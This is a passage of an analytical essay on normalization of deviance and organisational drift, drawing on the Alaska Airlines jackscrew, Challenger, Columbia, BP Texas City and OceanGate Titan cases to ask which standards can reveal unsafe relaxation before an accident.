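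Even so, a simple calculation would have shown that the next check was scheduled too late. At the average MD-80 wear rate from the 1991 survey, 0.0013 inches per 1,000 hours, wear over the 9,550 hours until that check would add about 0.012 inches. That would bring the more favourable reading of 0.033 inches to about 0.045, past the limit at which the manufacturer required a replacement, and the other reading, 0.040, to about 0.052. Dekker rightly says that without records no one at the airline could have followed the wear over time. But this calculation needs only one measurement, the average wear rate that the manufacturer had sent to Alaska six years earlier, and the date of the next check.

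The same numbers were no warning of a disaster. A nut worn to 0.052 inches would have been overdue for replacement but still strong. If the threads failed at around 0.093 inches, this nut must have worn at 0.006 to 0.007 inches per 1,000 hours over its last 8,900 hours, about five times the average rate. The manufacturer had seen such rates in six DC-9 nuts reported in 1967 and another in 1990, but it had changed the materials after the early cases and called the 1990 case not typical. Records from the 1993 and 1995 wear checks might have shown that this nut was wearing unusually fast, but they might also have been misleading. The NTSB found the measurement unreliable when mechanics made it on the airplane, and some of Alaska's home-made tools gave readings up to 0.005 inches lower than Boeing's.

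People can know that a margin is shrinking without knowing where it ends. When the jackscrew was due for greasing every 500 hours, one missed application would leave its threads without fresh grease for 1,000 hours, and extending the interval to 2,550 hours raised that to about 5,100. Anyone could have worked that out before approving the 1996 extension. A missed or inadequate greasing probably did occur. Dekker notes that the recovered jackscrew showed no sign of adequate greasing at the previous interval, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without adequate greasing.

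These calculations still rely on hindsight to pick out the right part, just as a reader of NASA's files relies on it to pick out the waivers on seals. An airline could avoid the problem by checking, for every part with a wear limit, whether the part will stay within that limit until someone next measures it. That would be tedious, but nobody would need to know in advance which part was going to break.

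### Is drift any easier to see than deviance?

Dekker's concept needs a baseline as much as Vaughan's does. To show that Alaska drifted, he compares an interval of 2,550 hours with one of 300, which he describes as an original engineering constraint that people later loosened. If standards change too much for anyone to identify deviance, no one can identify drift either, but if they are steady enough to identify drift, someone could have found it before the crash.

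Drift can also be called drift "into failure" only after a failure has occurred. Dekker writes that all open systems are continually adrift inside their safety envelopes, so an airline that stretched its maintenance intervals and never lost an airplane was drifting too. Whether people later call the change adaptation or drift into failure depends only on the outcome, and Dekker makes the same objection to the term "deviance". He characterises drift by five features: competition for scarce resources, small steps, sensitivity to small differences at the start, technology that behaves unpredictably, and protective bodies such as regulators that end up contributing to the failure. Most large companies in hazardous industries would match several of these, and he accepts that hardly any organisation escapes the first, so the list helps to explain a disaster but doesn't identify which companies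 are heading for one.

His term does have the advantage of carrying less blame. "Deviance" sounds like an accusation, though Vaughan didn't mean it as one. That is a good reason to choose the word carefully when people's careers are at stake, but the choice doesn't affect whether anyone can detect the process early.

In practice, Dekker treats drift as something that can be looked for before an accident. He asks how an organisation can monitor its own adaptations, and he wants another level of analysis in addition to counts of incidents and errors. He recommends bringing in people from other workplaces, because insiders stop noticing small steps that outsiders may see differently. Pruchnicki and Dekker (2013), in *Drifting into failure*, compare theories of accidents partly by how well they can track the erosion of safety margins over time. None of this would be worth doing if only hindsight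 could reveal the problem. The phrase "retrospective outsider" combines hindsight with an outside view, but an outsider can visit before the accident.

Stoop's *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) argues for abandoning the idea of drift, which it calls a "mystifying construct". It objects that people who explain an accident this way assume somebody departed from a rational, optimal way of working, and that they ignore what is known about engineering design and about the economic reasons for optimising.

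The Alaska case gives this objection some support. Nothing shows that Douglas's 300 hours was the right interval. After the crash, the FAA required an interval of 650 hours, more than twice as long, which the NTSB thought was probably adequate. One contributing cause of the crash was part of the original design. The older DC-8 had two jackscrews, but Douglas gave the DC-9 only one, with nothing to save the airplane if the nut lost all its threads, and the MD-80 inherited the design. An inquiry that looks only for gradual change would miss this weakness. Still, the intervals did lengthen, and the investigators named both extensions as contributing causes. Stoop gives a good reason to doubt that the earliest standard is always the best one, but it is still worth recording how far an organisation has moved from it.

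### Prevention without prediction

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian researcher on industrial disasters, identifies a different mistake. *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (Hopkins, 2023) responds to Dekker's attack on the Swiss cheese model, James Reason's picture of an accident as getting through holes in several layers of defence at once. Dekker had questioned the value of looking back for causes, arguing that the past does not entirely determine the future. Hopkins replies that this confuses sufficient causes with necessary ones. A sufficient cause makes the outcome inevitable, and someone who knew all the sufficient causes could predict accidents. A necessary cause is one without which the accident would not have happened. Preventing accidents requires knowing only necessary causes, preferably ones that somebody can control.

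The wear-check interval was a cause of this kind. Under the manufacturer's limit of 7,000 to 7,200 hours, Alaska would have had to measure the nut again more than 1,600 flight hours before the crash, when the nut was probably worn far beyond the point of replacement. That check could have prevented the crash even if no one foresaw it. Hopkins also argues that hindsight distorts judgment when people use it to assign blame, but helps when they use it to prevent the next accident, because it lets them see what the participants could not.

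This is a good answer to Dekker, but it only partly shows that drift can be identified early. Investigators usually find necessary causes after an accident, so finding them doesn't help the first organisation to fail in a new way. Hopkins was also defending accident investigation in general, not trying to show that anyone can spot drift while it is happening.

The critique applies most strongly to the accident claim. The nearest thing to a forecast in the Alaska case is a memorandum of November 12, 1999, eleven weeks before the crash. In it, the supervisor of the FAA office that oversaw the airline warned that without more inspectors "the risk of incidents or accidents at Alaska Airlines is heightened". The FAA more than doubled the office's staff after the crash. But the supervisor was asking for staff, did not mention jackscrews, and would have seemed equally prescient after any other accident.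 At least one other operator of these airplanes went even longer than Alaska between wear checks, so the long interval alone did not make a crash certain, and a heightened risk was about as much as anyone could honestly have claimed.

The warrant claim still holds, though the critique makes it harder to prove. A critic also has to account for facts such as the 1991 survey, which made the relaxation look reasonable. The case against the wear-check extension is still strong, because nobody had analysed the task and a nut already near the wear limit would probably pass it before the next check. The case against the early greasing extensions is weaker, because nobody knows Alaska's reasons for them.

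The shift claim is unaffected, and Dekker's history of the intervals depends on it. The NTSB then asked the FAA to look for the same kind of shift across the industry. It recommended reviewing every maintenance interval that could affect critical parts, to identify those that airlines or manufacturers had lengthened without adequate technical data. The review was to include parts that had never failed, at airlines that had never had a crash. The NTSB also asked that airlines permanently record the wear on each jackscrew and calculate the rate of wear.

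## Which standards could reveal deviance before the outcome, and when is relaxing them justified?

To carry out the review that the NTSB asked for after the Alaska Airlines crash, reviewers must first choose a standard to compare each maintenance interval with. There are four options: written rules, the original design expectation, the organisation's own public commitments, and the true safety boundary, which is the point where the system fails. People rarely know the true boundary in advance, but they write down the other three before any accident, so an auditor can read them.

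| Standard | When an auditor can read it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Before an accident | They flag a lot of competent work and miss dangers that comply with them |
| Original design expectation | Before an accident | The designers may have been too cautious, or simply wrong |
| Public commitment | Before an accident | It is often vague, and an organisation can avoid it by promising little |
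| True safety boundary | Usually only after a failure | The warning comes too late |

### Written rules

Checking conduct against a rulebook is simple, but it leads to over-diagnosis. Competent people depart from written rules all the time, because whoever wrote the rules could not foresee every situation. Vaughan makes this point in comparing NASA with the US Forest Service, whose firefighters also have to judge risks in conditions nobody fully knows. Trade unions exploit this when their members "work to rule", following every procedure exactly so that output falls. If ordinary work includes hundreds of harmless departures, an auditor who reports them all will make the dangerous one hard to find, and staff will learn to ignore the audit.

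Rules can also allow exceptions. Members of the Presidential Commission were angry that Lawrence Mulloy had "waived" the launch constraint on the booster seals, apparently thinking this meant he had ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review. According to Vaughan, a launch constraint was meant to trigger that review and did not ground the shuttle. She found a similar misunderstanding about the phrase "acceptable risk", which astonished Richard Feynman when he saw it in the engineering charts for the boosters. The same phrase appeared in the charts for other parts of the shuttle, because a 1981 procedure required engineers to decide before each launch whether the remaining risks were acceptable. The phrase therefore showed that they had followed the procedure, but did not establish whether the seals were safe.

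Breaking a rule is more informative when the rule is easy to follow and has an obvious purpose, though few rules in a large organisation are so clear-cut. *Complacency*, an article on the website of the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, mentions flight data showing that business pilots often skipped the required check of their flight controls before take-off. An auditor can reasonably worry about that without knowing much else, since the check is quick and a jammed control can kill everyone on board.

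### The original design expectation

NASA had an explicit design standard for the shuttle's insulating foam. Its specification barred the external fuel tank from shedding any debris from its critical zone during launch, except material lost to normal heating. The heat shield's specification required it to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a one-gram paper clip dropped from 80 centimetres. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that, over the whole program, shuttles came back with an average of 143 divots in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. The debris ban was still in force when Spaceflight Now reported on the Board's hearings in April 2003, two months after the loss of Columbia.

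Once NASA flew again without stopping the debris, about 21 years before the accident, anyone with the specification and the first inspection report could have shown that what NASA accepted had shifted away from the specification. The specification is a valuable standard because it records what the designers thought the system needed to be safe, before a launch schedule gave anyone a reason to prefer a different answer.

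The designers could still have been wrong, as Douglas may have been about greasing the jackscrew every 300 hours. A ban on all debris is also no longer a useful warning once nearly every flight violates it. The violations show that NASA had abandoned its original standard, but not which flight should have worried people most.

NASA had also designed the shuttle expecting launch and re-entry to damage some tiles, and it had budgeted for replacing them. Damage from foam therefore seemed harmless, because it added to repair work that NASA already planned to do. An auditor would have needed to ask what caused the damage, as well as whether NASA expected to repair tiles.

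### Public commitments

NASA declared the shuttle "operational" after its fourth flight. After Challenger, it reversed that position and repeatedly told the press that it would always treat the shuttle as an experimental vehicle and put safety ahead of schedule. Vaughan describes how later successful flights revived the belief that the shuttle was operational, which helped to justify cutting safety staff. A journalist could have compared those cuts with NASA's promise without seeing any engineering files.

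Another advantage of a public commitment is that the organisation chose it. Managers can complain that an outsider has misunderstood their technology, but they can't as easily say this about a standard they announced themselves. AI developers' published safety frameworks are commitments of this kind. They set out the safeguards required for a model's capabilities or behaviors.

A commitment is a usable standard only if it specifies something a reader can check, such as a number, a deadline or an action the organisation will take. "Safety comes first" fails this test because it is compatible with almost any individual decision to launch. An organisation that expects an audit can keep its promises vague or make fewer of them, so simply counting broken promises favours organisations that never promised much.

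### The true safety boundary

The true boundary is the most important standard and the hardest to use. Starbuck and Milliken argue that organisations "fine-tune" a successful system, cutting a little here and there, until a serious failure occurs, which would mean that they learn where the boundary is by crossing it.

Engineers can sometimes find the boundary for a single part by breaking it in a laboratory. Before the loss of Columbia, NASA had not tested what would happen if a large piece of foam struck the front edge of a wing. Such a test would have located a boundary without endangering a crew, but only for one part under one set of conditions. The boundary for the whole shuttle would have remained unknown.

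Dekker is therefore right that deviance from the true boundary appears only afterwards, but deviance from written standards can be visible earlier. The original design expectation is usually the best written standard for showing that a shift has occurred, because it concerns the hazard itself. Public commitments are most useful to people without access to the files. Broken rules can suggest where to look, but they are weak evidence on their own.

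### The paper trail

Vaughan reconstructed the booster decisions in chronological order and found the same five steps repeating. Engineers found a signal of potential danger, such as a damaged ring. The organisation officially acknowledged it. Engineers reviewed the evidence, and the organisation officially accepted the risk. Then it launched the next shuttle.

The official acknowledgement rules out ignorance, because it shows that people in the organisation had recognised the signal as a possible danger. The official acceptance shows that they dealt with the danger at least partly by reclassifying it, while the hardware problem continued. Both acts leave dated documents, so an auditor can look for the sequence while it is still under way.

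The foam that destroyed Columbia came from the left "bipod ramp", a wedge of insulation where the front of the shuttle attached to the tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off the same place six times before.

| Flight | Foam lost | What NASA recorded at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | An anomaly, closed after tile repairs |
| January 1990 | Part of a divot up to 28 inches across | An anomaly, closed with a probable cause and a partial fix |
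| June 1992 | About 26 by 10 inches | Two anomalies, one closed as an "accepted flight risk" and the other as "not considered a flight or safety issue" |
| October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Nothing, because nobody noticed |
| March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Nothing, because nobody noticed |
| October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | An "action" to find the cause, with no anomaly declared |

When NASA declared an anomaly, it had to either resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the shuttle. In 1983, NASA closed an anomaly involving lost foam because workers had repaired the tiles, and the launch documents did not mention correcting the foam loss. In 1992, two offices gave incompatible reasons for closing the same problem. One called it an accepted risk, which NASA defined as a threat whose circumstances were unlikely to recur, although this was the third known loss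 of foam from the same spot.

The clearest change came in October 2002. NASA's photographic analysts recommended declaring an anomaly, as the agency had done after every earlier loss it knew about. Managers declined and asked the tank project to report on the cause by December 5, even though the next shuttle was due to launch on November 10. They later moved the deadline until after Columbia's planned return. All of this was on file before Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003. An auditor could have noticed that NASA was treating a familiar event less seriously than it had in 1983, even without knowing that foam could break a wing.

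An auditor who looked only for complaints would have missed the change. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one the booster engineers wrote before Challenger. This is what we would expect from normalization, since people seldom write worried memos about something they consider normal.

The five steps have limited use in diagnosing normalization of deviance, because any well-run engineering program also finds problems, acknowledges them, reviews them and accepts some. The sequence is evidence that a standard has shifted, but whether the shift was justified depends on the quality of the review.

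It also takes a lot of work to follow. More than 700 shuttle parts had the same official failure category as the boosters, so an auditor who did not know which part would cause the disaster would have had several hundred files to read. The files that are easiest to read may also be the least useful. Vaughan describes how thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level of NASA's launch review shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top, and the contradictory data was left out. She could recover the details only because the Presidential Commission had made NASA hand over its records, more than 122,000 pages of which went to the National Archives.

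### Comparing with the original limit

The records also show how each decision could look modest. Vaughan found that the first decision to accept damage set a numerical standard and, after a successful flight, became a precedent for later decisions. One manager told her about accepting the first anomaly, "You can't go back." When new damage appeared, engineers compared it with what they had already accepted.

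Small increases compound when each review starts from the limit set by the last one. If reviewers allow 10 percent more damage each time, ten reviews raise the limit to about 2.6 times its original value (1.1^10), although nobody approved an increase of more than 10 percent.

The remedy is to compare current practice with the original standard instead of the most recent exception. An auditor records the original limit, the current practice and the evidence offered for each change. The people responsible then have to justify the total change as if it were a new proposal.

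Engineers effectively applied this test to the foam. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they said "they would have had a difficult time clearing Columbia for flight" if they had known before its first flight how much debris the tank would shed. NASA accepted the damage after the fact because the shuttle had returned safely.

NASA's categories encouraged the opposite comparison. After Challenger, it began to sort problems into "in-family", meaning engineers had seen and understood them before, and "out-of-family". The purpose was to direct attention to new problems. But managers could approve a result outside the limits as in-family if NASA had encountered it before, so each approval enlarged the category, and violations received less attention because they were familiar.

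An organisation can apply the original-standard test in practice. After Columbia, NASA created an engineering and safety center to re-examine recurring problems, dating back to the start of the shuttle program, that engineers had judged harmless. Vaughan doubted whether the center would have enough influence to overturn long-established judgments, but that doubt concerns the center's authority rather than the test itself.

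If a change fails the test, nobody has yet justified the total change, though someone may still be able to. The auditor also has to decide which standard counts as original. The oldest document is not always the right choice, as the jackscrew intervals showed. The limit that applied when the organisation began operating the system is a better candidate, particularly if the file explains how engineers arrived at it. That baseline should stay until a review considers all the evidence and the full distance from the limit, rather than only the latest step. The review's conclusion can then reasonably become the new baseline.

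### The parallel with complacency

Researchers who study how people supervise automatic equipment have faced a similar problem with the word "complacency". When a pilot or control-room operator misses a warning, investigators often conclude that the person was complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that to conclude this is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted by Aerossurance). They argued that an operator can be called complacent only by comparison with an optimal rate of checking, which the investigator has to define first.

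Suppose an operator has several instruments to watch, and the best use of their time is to check one of them every ten minutes. If a fault appears on that instrument at a random moment and lasts two minutes, an operator who checks exactly on schedule will miss it 80 percent of the time. Missing the fault is therefore poor evidence of complacency, and someone who checks only once an hour may catch it by luck.

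Researchers have not always kept to this principle. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on the subject, defines complacency partly as checking below a "normative rate". But it also notes that researchers have often measured complacency simply by whether people missed a failure or responded too slowly, which makes the outcome the standard again.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a way to avoid this. It models a flight simulation in which people divided their attention between several tasks, one of them automated, and calculates the penalty for each way of dividing it. People's actual checking can then be compared with the best possible checking. In data from earlier experiments, people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable checked less efficiently. However, the best strategy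 in the model was the same however reliable the automation was. Many operators would expect a machine that rarely fails to need fewer checks, so judging them complacent for checking less depends heavily on whether the model is right.

People can reason the same way outside a laboratory. In May 2015, a team of British track workers near Doncaster walked back from their work site while trains were still running, and nothing happened. They assumed they could do the same after lunch, and this time they had a near miss. All of them later agreed that complacency had played a part, according to rail investigators cited by Aerossurance.

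That diagnosis would have been reasonable before lunch. One safe walk is only about 1 percent more likely if the risk is one in ten thousand than if it is one in a hundred (0.9999 ÷ 0.99), so the team learned almost nothing about the danger from it. Anyone could have calculated this without knowing what would happen next.

A critic who says that an organisation relaxed a standard too far also needs to say how far the evidence would have justified relaxing it. Otherwise, calling the decision "unwarranted" means little more than that an accident followed it.

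### How much can 24 safe trials prove?

Suppose an organisation has operated a system 24 times without a failure, the number of safe shuttle flights NASA had made before the Challenger disaster. All 24 trials took place under similar conditions, and the organisation is now considering operating under a new one. Before the first trial, three hypotheses seemed equally likely. The system could be harmless, with a 0.1 percent chance of failure per trial; steadily dangerous, with a 5 percent chance; or conditionally dangerous, with a 0.1 percent chance under the old conditions and a 50 percent chance under the new one.

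Bayes' rule is the standard method for updating probabilities on evidence. It multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

If the system is harmless, the probability of 24 safe trials is 0.999^24, or 0.976. If it is steadily dangerous, the probability is 0.95^24, or 0.292. If it is conditionally dangerous, the probability is again 0.976, because every trial took place under the old conditions. Since the three cases started with equal probabilities, dividing each figure by their sum, 2.244, gives the updated probability of each case.

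| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Probability of 24 safe trials | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 33.3% | 0.976 | 43.5% |
| Steadily dangerous | 33.3% | 0.292 | 13.0% |
| Conditionally dangerous | 33.3% | 0.976 | 43.5% |

The risk on the next trial is the average of the three failure rates, weighted by these probabilities.

- **Old conditions, before the trials:** (0.1% + 5% + 0.1%) ÷ 3 = 1.7%
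- **Old conditions, after the trials:** (0.435 × 0.1%) + (0.130 × 5%) + (0.435 × 0.1%) = 0.7%
- **New condition, before the trials:** (0.1% + 5% + 50%) ÷ 3 = 18%
- **New condition, after the trials:** (0.435 × 0.1%) + (0.130 × 5%) + (0.435 × 50%) = 22%

The 24 safe trials gave the organisation evidence about the old conditions, where the estimated risk has fallen by more than half, so it would be wrong to dismiss them as mere luck. Whether a risk of 0.7 percent is low enough depends on how bad a failure would be. A company might accept that risk for a cargo drone but not for a crew of seven.

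The same safe record has raised the estimated risk under the new condition. The safe trials made the hypothesis of steady danger less likely and shifted its lost probability equally to the other two hypotheses, one of which predicts failure half the time under the new condition. More trials under the old conditions could not distinguish between these two, because harmless and conditionally dangerous systems behave identically under those conditions. Even after a million safe trials, they would remain equally likely, and the estimated risk under the new condition would be about 25 percent.

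Testing under the new condition is far more informative. One trial without a failure would reduce the estimated risk from 22 percent to about 15 percent, and five would reduce it to about 2 percent. But the first trial has an estimated 22 percent chance of failing, so the organisation should run it where a failure would hurt nobody. Thiokol tested one part of the joint this way, in its bench tests of cold O-rings.

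The example leaves out near misses because it counts each trial only as safe or failed. Suppose that after the 24 safe trials an inspector finds damage that is ten times as likely in a steadily dangerous system as under either of the other hypotheses. This one finding would raise the probability of steady danger from 13 percent to about 60 percent, and the estimated risk under the old conditions to 3 percent, higher than before the first trial. A count of NASA's 24 safe returns also leaves out its damaged seals.

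### Signs of sound updating

Real organisations rarely have failure rates this tidy. But the same reasoning suggests some signs an auditor can look for in the files, though each has loopholes.

An organisation that is learning from evidence can write down, before the trials begin, which results would justify relaxing the standard and which would make it stop. NASA partly did this for the booster seals by calculating a maximum erosion against which later flights could be checked. When the erosion of one ring exceeded that maximum in 1985, Mulloy explained why the calculation did not apply to it. The explanation may have been sincere, but a limit has little value if people can explain away every result that exceeds it. An organisation can also state its criteria in advance but make them so loose that no result will ever fail them. The auditor should therefore ask what happened the last time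 a result fell outside a limit set in advance.

It must also have been possible for the evidence to count against relaxing the standard. Vaughan found that NASA engineers were reassured by undamaged seals and, later, by frequent damage. Both results cannot support the same conclusion, because in probability theory a person's confidence before a test equals the average of the confidence they would have after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If an undamaged seal should make engineers more confident that the joint is safe, a damaged one should make them less confident.

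The engineers had a partial defence, because their procedure for positioning the rings made erosion more likely. But by the same reasoning, they should have been ready to treat an undamaged ring as evidence against their model of the joint.

This check also has a loophole, because a test that could fail may still be almost certain to pass. In the worked example, even a consistently dangerous system survives 95 percent of single trials, so surviving one is only weak evidence that the system is safe. An auditor should ask how likely a bad result would have been if the system were dangerous.

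Organisations can also choose which results to count. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) examined whether data from before the Challenger disaster could have predicted the failure. A University of Waterloo teaching note uses the study to warn students about judging a trend from only part of the data.

If an organisation follows the evidence, its standards should sometimes tighten. This is easy to check, but the result can mislead unless each hazard is checked separately. NASA did stop flying, sometimes for months, to correct faults such as damaged wiring, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board points out, but its treatment of foam became more and more relaxed. Even for a single hazard, repeated loosening can be innocent, because careful engineers often begin with a limit that they expect to be too strict. Whether the limit tightened after bad news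 is more revealing. When a large piece of foam came off in October 2002, NASA downgraded the problem instead of tightening its standard.

Finally, the organisation should not extend its conclusions to conditions it has not tested. NASA had years of experience with foam hitting the tiles on the underside of the shuttle, but the piece that destroyed Columbia hit the front edge of a wing, which had reinforced carbon panels instead of tiles. The piece lost in October 2002 had hit part of a booster without causing serious harm, but that was no evidence of how the wing would withstand a strike.

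Taken too literally, this requirement would forbid every new trial, because each differs from the last in some respect that a critic could call untested. Managers can also get around it by describing the tested conditions broadly enough to include the next launch. The requirement is reasonable only when someone can explain how the difference might matter. This was easy for the O-rings because Thiokol's bench tests had already measured the effect of cold.

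An organisation could satisfy all these checks and still get the answer it wanted by choosing convenient starting probabilities, which statisticians call a prior. In the worked example, suppose a manager starts by giving the conditional danger a probability of only 2 percent and the other two hypotheses 49 percent each. After the same 24 safe trials, the same calculation lowers the estimated risk under the new condition from 3.5 percent to 2.7 percent, so the manager can say that the safe record supports going ahead.

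Whether the safe trials raise or lower the estimated risk under the new condition depends on how the starting probability is divided between the harmless and conditionally dangerous hypotheses. The estimate rises if the conditionally dangerous hypothesis has more than about a tenth of their combined probability, and falls if it has less. The trials cannot show which division is right, because their results are equally likely under both hypotheses.

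The auditor can at least ask the organisation to record its prior, with reasons, before the trials and to repeat the calculation with a sceptic's figures. The manager and the sceptic agree about the old conditions, because the safe record cuts the estimated risk by more than half on either prior. Relaxing the standard there is justified if the remaining risk is tolerable. Their estimates for the new condition differ widely, at 2.7 percent and 22 percent, so the organisation has no good basis for relaxing the standard there until it has run the missing test.

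## Has anyone made the diagnosis before the outcome was known?

Hindsight cannot have shaped a diagnosis written before the outcome was known, so such a diagnosis is harder to dismiss than a claim, made after an accident, that an auditor with the right files could have seen the problem. Investigators of four well-known disasters had a diagnosis of this kind to read, and in 2026 critics of NASA wrote another before a flight that ended safely.

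| Written | By | About | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 31, 1985 | Roger Boisjoly, engineer at Morton Thiokol | Shuttle booster seals | Challenger broke apart six months later |
| March 2000 | A team led by Henry McDonald of NASA | The shuttle program | Columbia broke apart almost three years later |
| January 2005 | Telos, a consulting firm | BP's Texas City refinery | An explosion killed 15 people two months later |
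| January 18, 2018 | David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations | The submersible Titan | Titan imploded more than five years later |
| Early 2026 | Charles Camarda, former astronaut | The heat shield for Artemis II | The crew came home safely that April |

### A warning about one part

Boisjoly addressed his memo to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, and his own manager countersigned it. The full text is in the Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials*. Boisjoly wrote that Thiokol's position on the seals, to fly without fear of failure while engineers worked toward a better design, was "mistakenly accepted". He thought the damaged nozzle joint from the April 1985 flight, whose primary ring had never sealed, had changed matters drastically. If the primary ring failed to seal in a joint between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held,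 because the backup ring could not move fast enough as the joint opened. He expected a failure there to kill people.

Boisjoly's phrase "mistakenly accepted" is a warrant claim, and he supported it with a physical reason that a manager could check. His standard was in effect the requirement NASA had waived in 1983, that the joint should survive the failure of one ring, although he did not mention the waiver. He also made a conditional accident claim, that Thiokol risked losing a flight unless it immediately gave a dedicated team the job of fixing the joint, but he did not ask anyone to stop flying.

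On paper, Thiokol did much of what Boisjoly asked. His boss stamped the memo "company private", but the company made the team official, and it first met on August 15, as Boisjoly recounts in a later essay on the Online Ethics Center's site. A week later, his colleague Arnie Thompson recommended thicker rings and extra shims as a stopgap. In Thompson's example, these would nearly double the squeeze on the ring. He noted that some of the better long-term solutions would take several years and that flights were continuing in the meantime. Five more shuttles launched safely. On the morning of January 27, 1986, an executive rereading the memo could have concluded from the team's work and the five good flights that Boisjoly had been too pessimistic.

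Boisjoly had identified the right joint and the right consequence in his memo, but he did not mention temperature, so even a reader who accepted all of it would not have known to stop a launch because of cold. He and Thompson made the case against launching in the cold the night before the launch. Lund, who had received the memo six months earlier, first agreed with them and then reversed himself.

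Like Boisjoly, Richard Cook warned about the seals that July. He worked in a NASA branch that determined how much money the shuttle program would need. On July 23 he wrote to his superior that potential failure of the seals was already compromising flight safety, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Concern about the seals had therefore spread beyond the engineers who worked on them.

### Warnings about an organisation's habits

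In 1999 inspectors found damaged wiring in every shuttle, and NASA grounded the fleet for repairs. It also asked Henry McDonald, the director of its Ames Research Center, to lead an independent review of shuttle systems and maintenance, drawing on civilian and military aviation. The review produced NASA's *Shuttle Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000).

The team concluded that safety was suffering partly from "success-engendered safety optimism". It had seen several examples of what it considered too much comfort with accepted risks that had apparently turned out well. This is a warrant claim about the whole program, since the team thought NASA was drawing more reassurance from its record than the record could support. The team's conclusion is also close to Vaughan's description of the booster decisions, and NASA had received it almost three years before Columbia broke apart during its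 return on February 1, 2003.

The team did not predict that loss. NASA's associate administrator for space flight, who had commissioned the review, stressed that the team "fully endorsed" further flights once the agency had dealt with the most urgent recommendations. That summary comes from NASA, which had an interest in reading the report that way, but the team could endorse further flights and still warn about attitudes.

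The number of findings is another reason not to make too much of the passage. A month after the accident, the team's chairman recalled in *Statement of Henry McDonald on appearing before the CAIB, March 6, 2003* that it had produced more than 90. With that many findings about a single program, at least one was likely to look like a prediction of almost any accident that followed. A manager who took the warning about optimism seriously would have had good reason to investigate the foam lost in October 2002 more urgently, but the warning applied equally to every other risk NASA had accepted.

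Employees at BP's Texas City refinery gave warning before an explosion and fire there killed 15 workers and injured about 180 other people on March 23, 2005. After a fatal accident in September 2004, the plant manager, Don Parus, commissioned a survey to get the "brutal facts" about employees' attitudes. Telos finished it in January 2005. Workers ranked "making money" as management's highest priority and "people" as its lowest, according to the trade magazine ISHN. PBS (2010) quotes a safety audit, also from shortly before the explosion, which found that many of the plant's more than 2,000 employees came to work with an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents".

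The survey of workers was a remarkably good warning of danger but a weaker diagnosis of normalization, because people who have come to regard a danger as normal do not usually go to work afraid of it. Some of BP's specialists were alarmed too. More than two years before the explosion, they had told their bosses that the site could have a "major site incident", according to ISHN's summary of a CBS broadcast, *BP's own experts knew of risks at Texas plant* (2006). If anyone at BP had normalized the plant's condition, it was more likely the people who set its budget, and a survey of workers would not have shown how those people reasoned.

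The survey also had no technical limit to compare practice with, so it could not show that practice had shifted. Nor could Parus tell from it what to fix first. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident* (2005) reports that all the deaths occurred in or around work trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the release. A question about management's priorities was unlikely to draw anyone's attention to where the trailers stood, and they were still there at the time of the explosion, two months after Parus received the survey's findings.

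### A standard that OceanGate never adopted

OceanGate built Titan, a carbon-fiber submersible, to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. The company's chief executive, Stockton Rush, asked David Lochridge to inspect the vessel. Lochridge reported in OceanGate's *Cyclops 2 Quality Control Inspection Report* (2018) that he could not inspect the viewport thoroughly because engineers had already installed it, and that the engineering director refused his request for the results of its pressure tests. He also found pits and scratches on the outside of the forward dome.

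Rush met Lochridge the next day and told him there had to be "some confidence in senior management", according to the transcript quoted in Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*. Lochridge later testified that the company fired him for raising concerns. The industry objected too. The exhibits on the U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible* page include a Marine Technology Society letter to OceanGate dated March 27, 2018. The signers were uneasy about the company's experimental approach and urged it to have Titan certified by an outside body, as was usual for passenger submersibles. OceanGate never had it certified. On June 18, 2023, Titan imploded while descending to the wreck, killing Rush and four others.

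Lochridge and the letter's signers relied on a clear industry standard when they argued that OceanGate did not have the evidence it needed before putting people in the vessel. Titan is a good example of an early warning, but it doesn't illustrate normalization well, because OceanGate had rejected certification from the start and so had not drifted away from it. Anyone could see the gap between the company's practice and the industry standard in 2018 without tracing a gradual change.

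The hull that Lochridge had worried about later cracked, and OceanGate replaced it with the one that imploded. His specific observations about the first hull therefore can't explain the accident, but his complaint about missing evidence has held up much better. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) criticised OceanGate's engineering process and found that the company had misjudged the hull's condition from its own strain and sound sensors. According to The Jerusalem Post, Rush had set every alert threshold in that monitoring system himself and had opposed an audible alarm. If OceanGate came to accept signs of damage as normal, the evidence would be in the sensor data from later dives, which didn't yet exist in 2018.

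Lochridge's testimony at the Coast Guard's 2024 hearing was more emphatic than these inspection entries. "I knew that hull would fail," he said. He may well have thought so at the time, but given what Fischhoff found about memory, the inspection report is better evidence of what he could show in 2018.

### The heat shield on Artemis II

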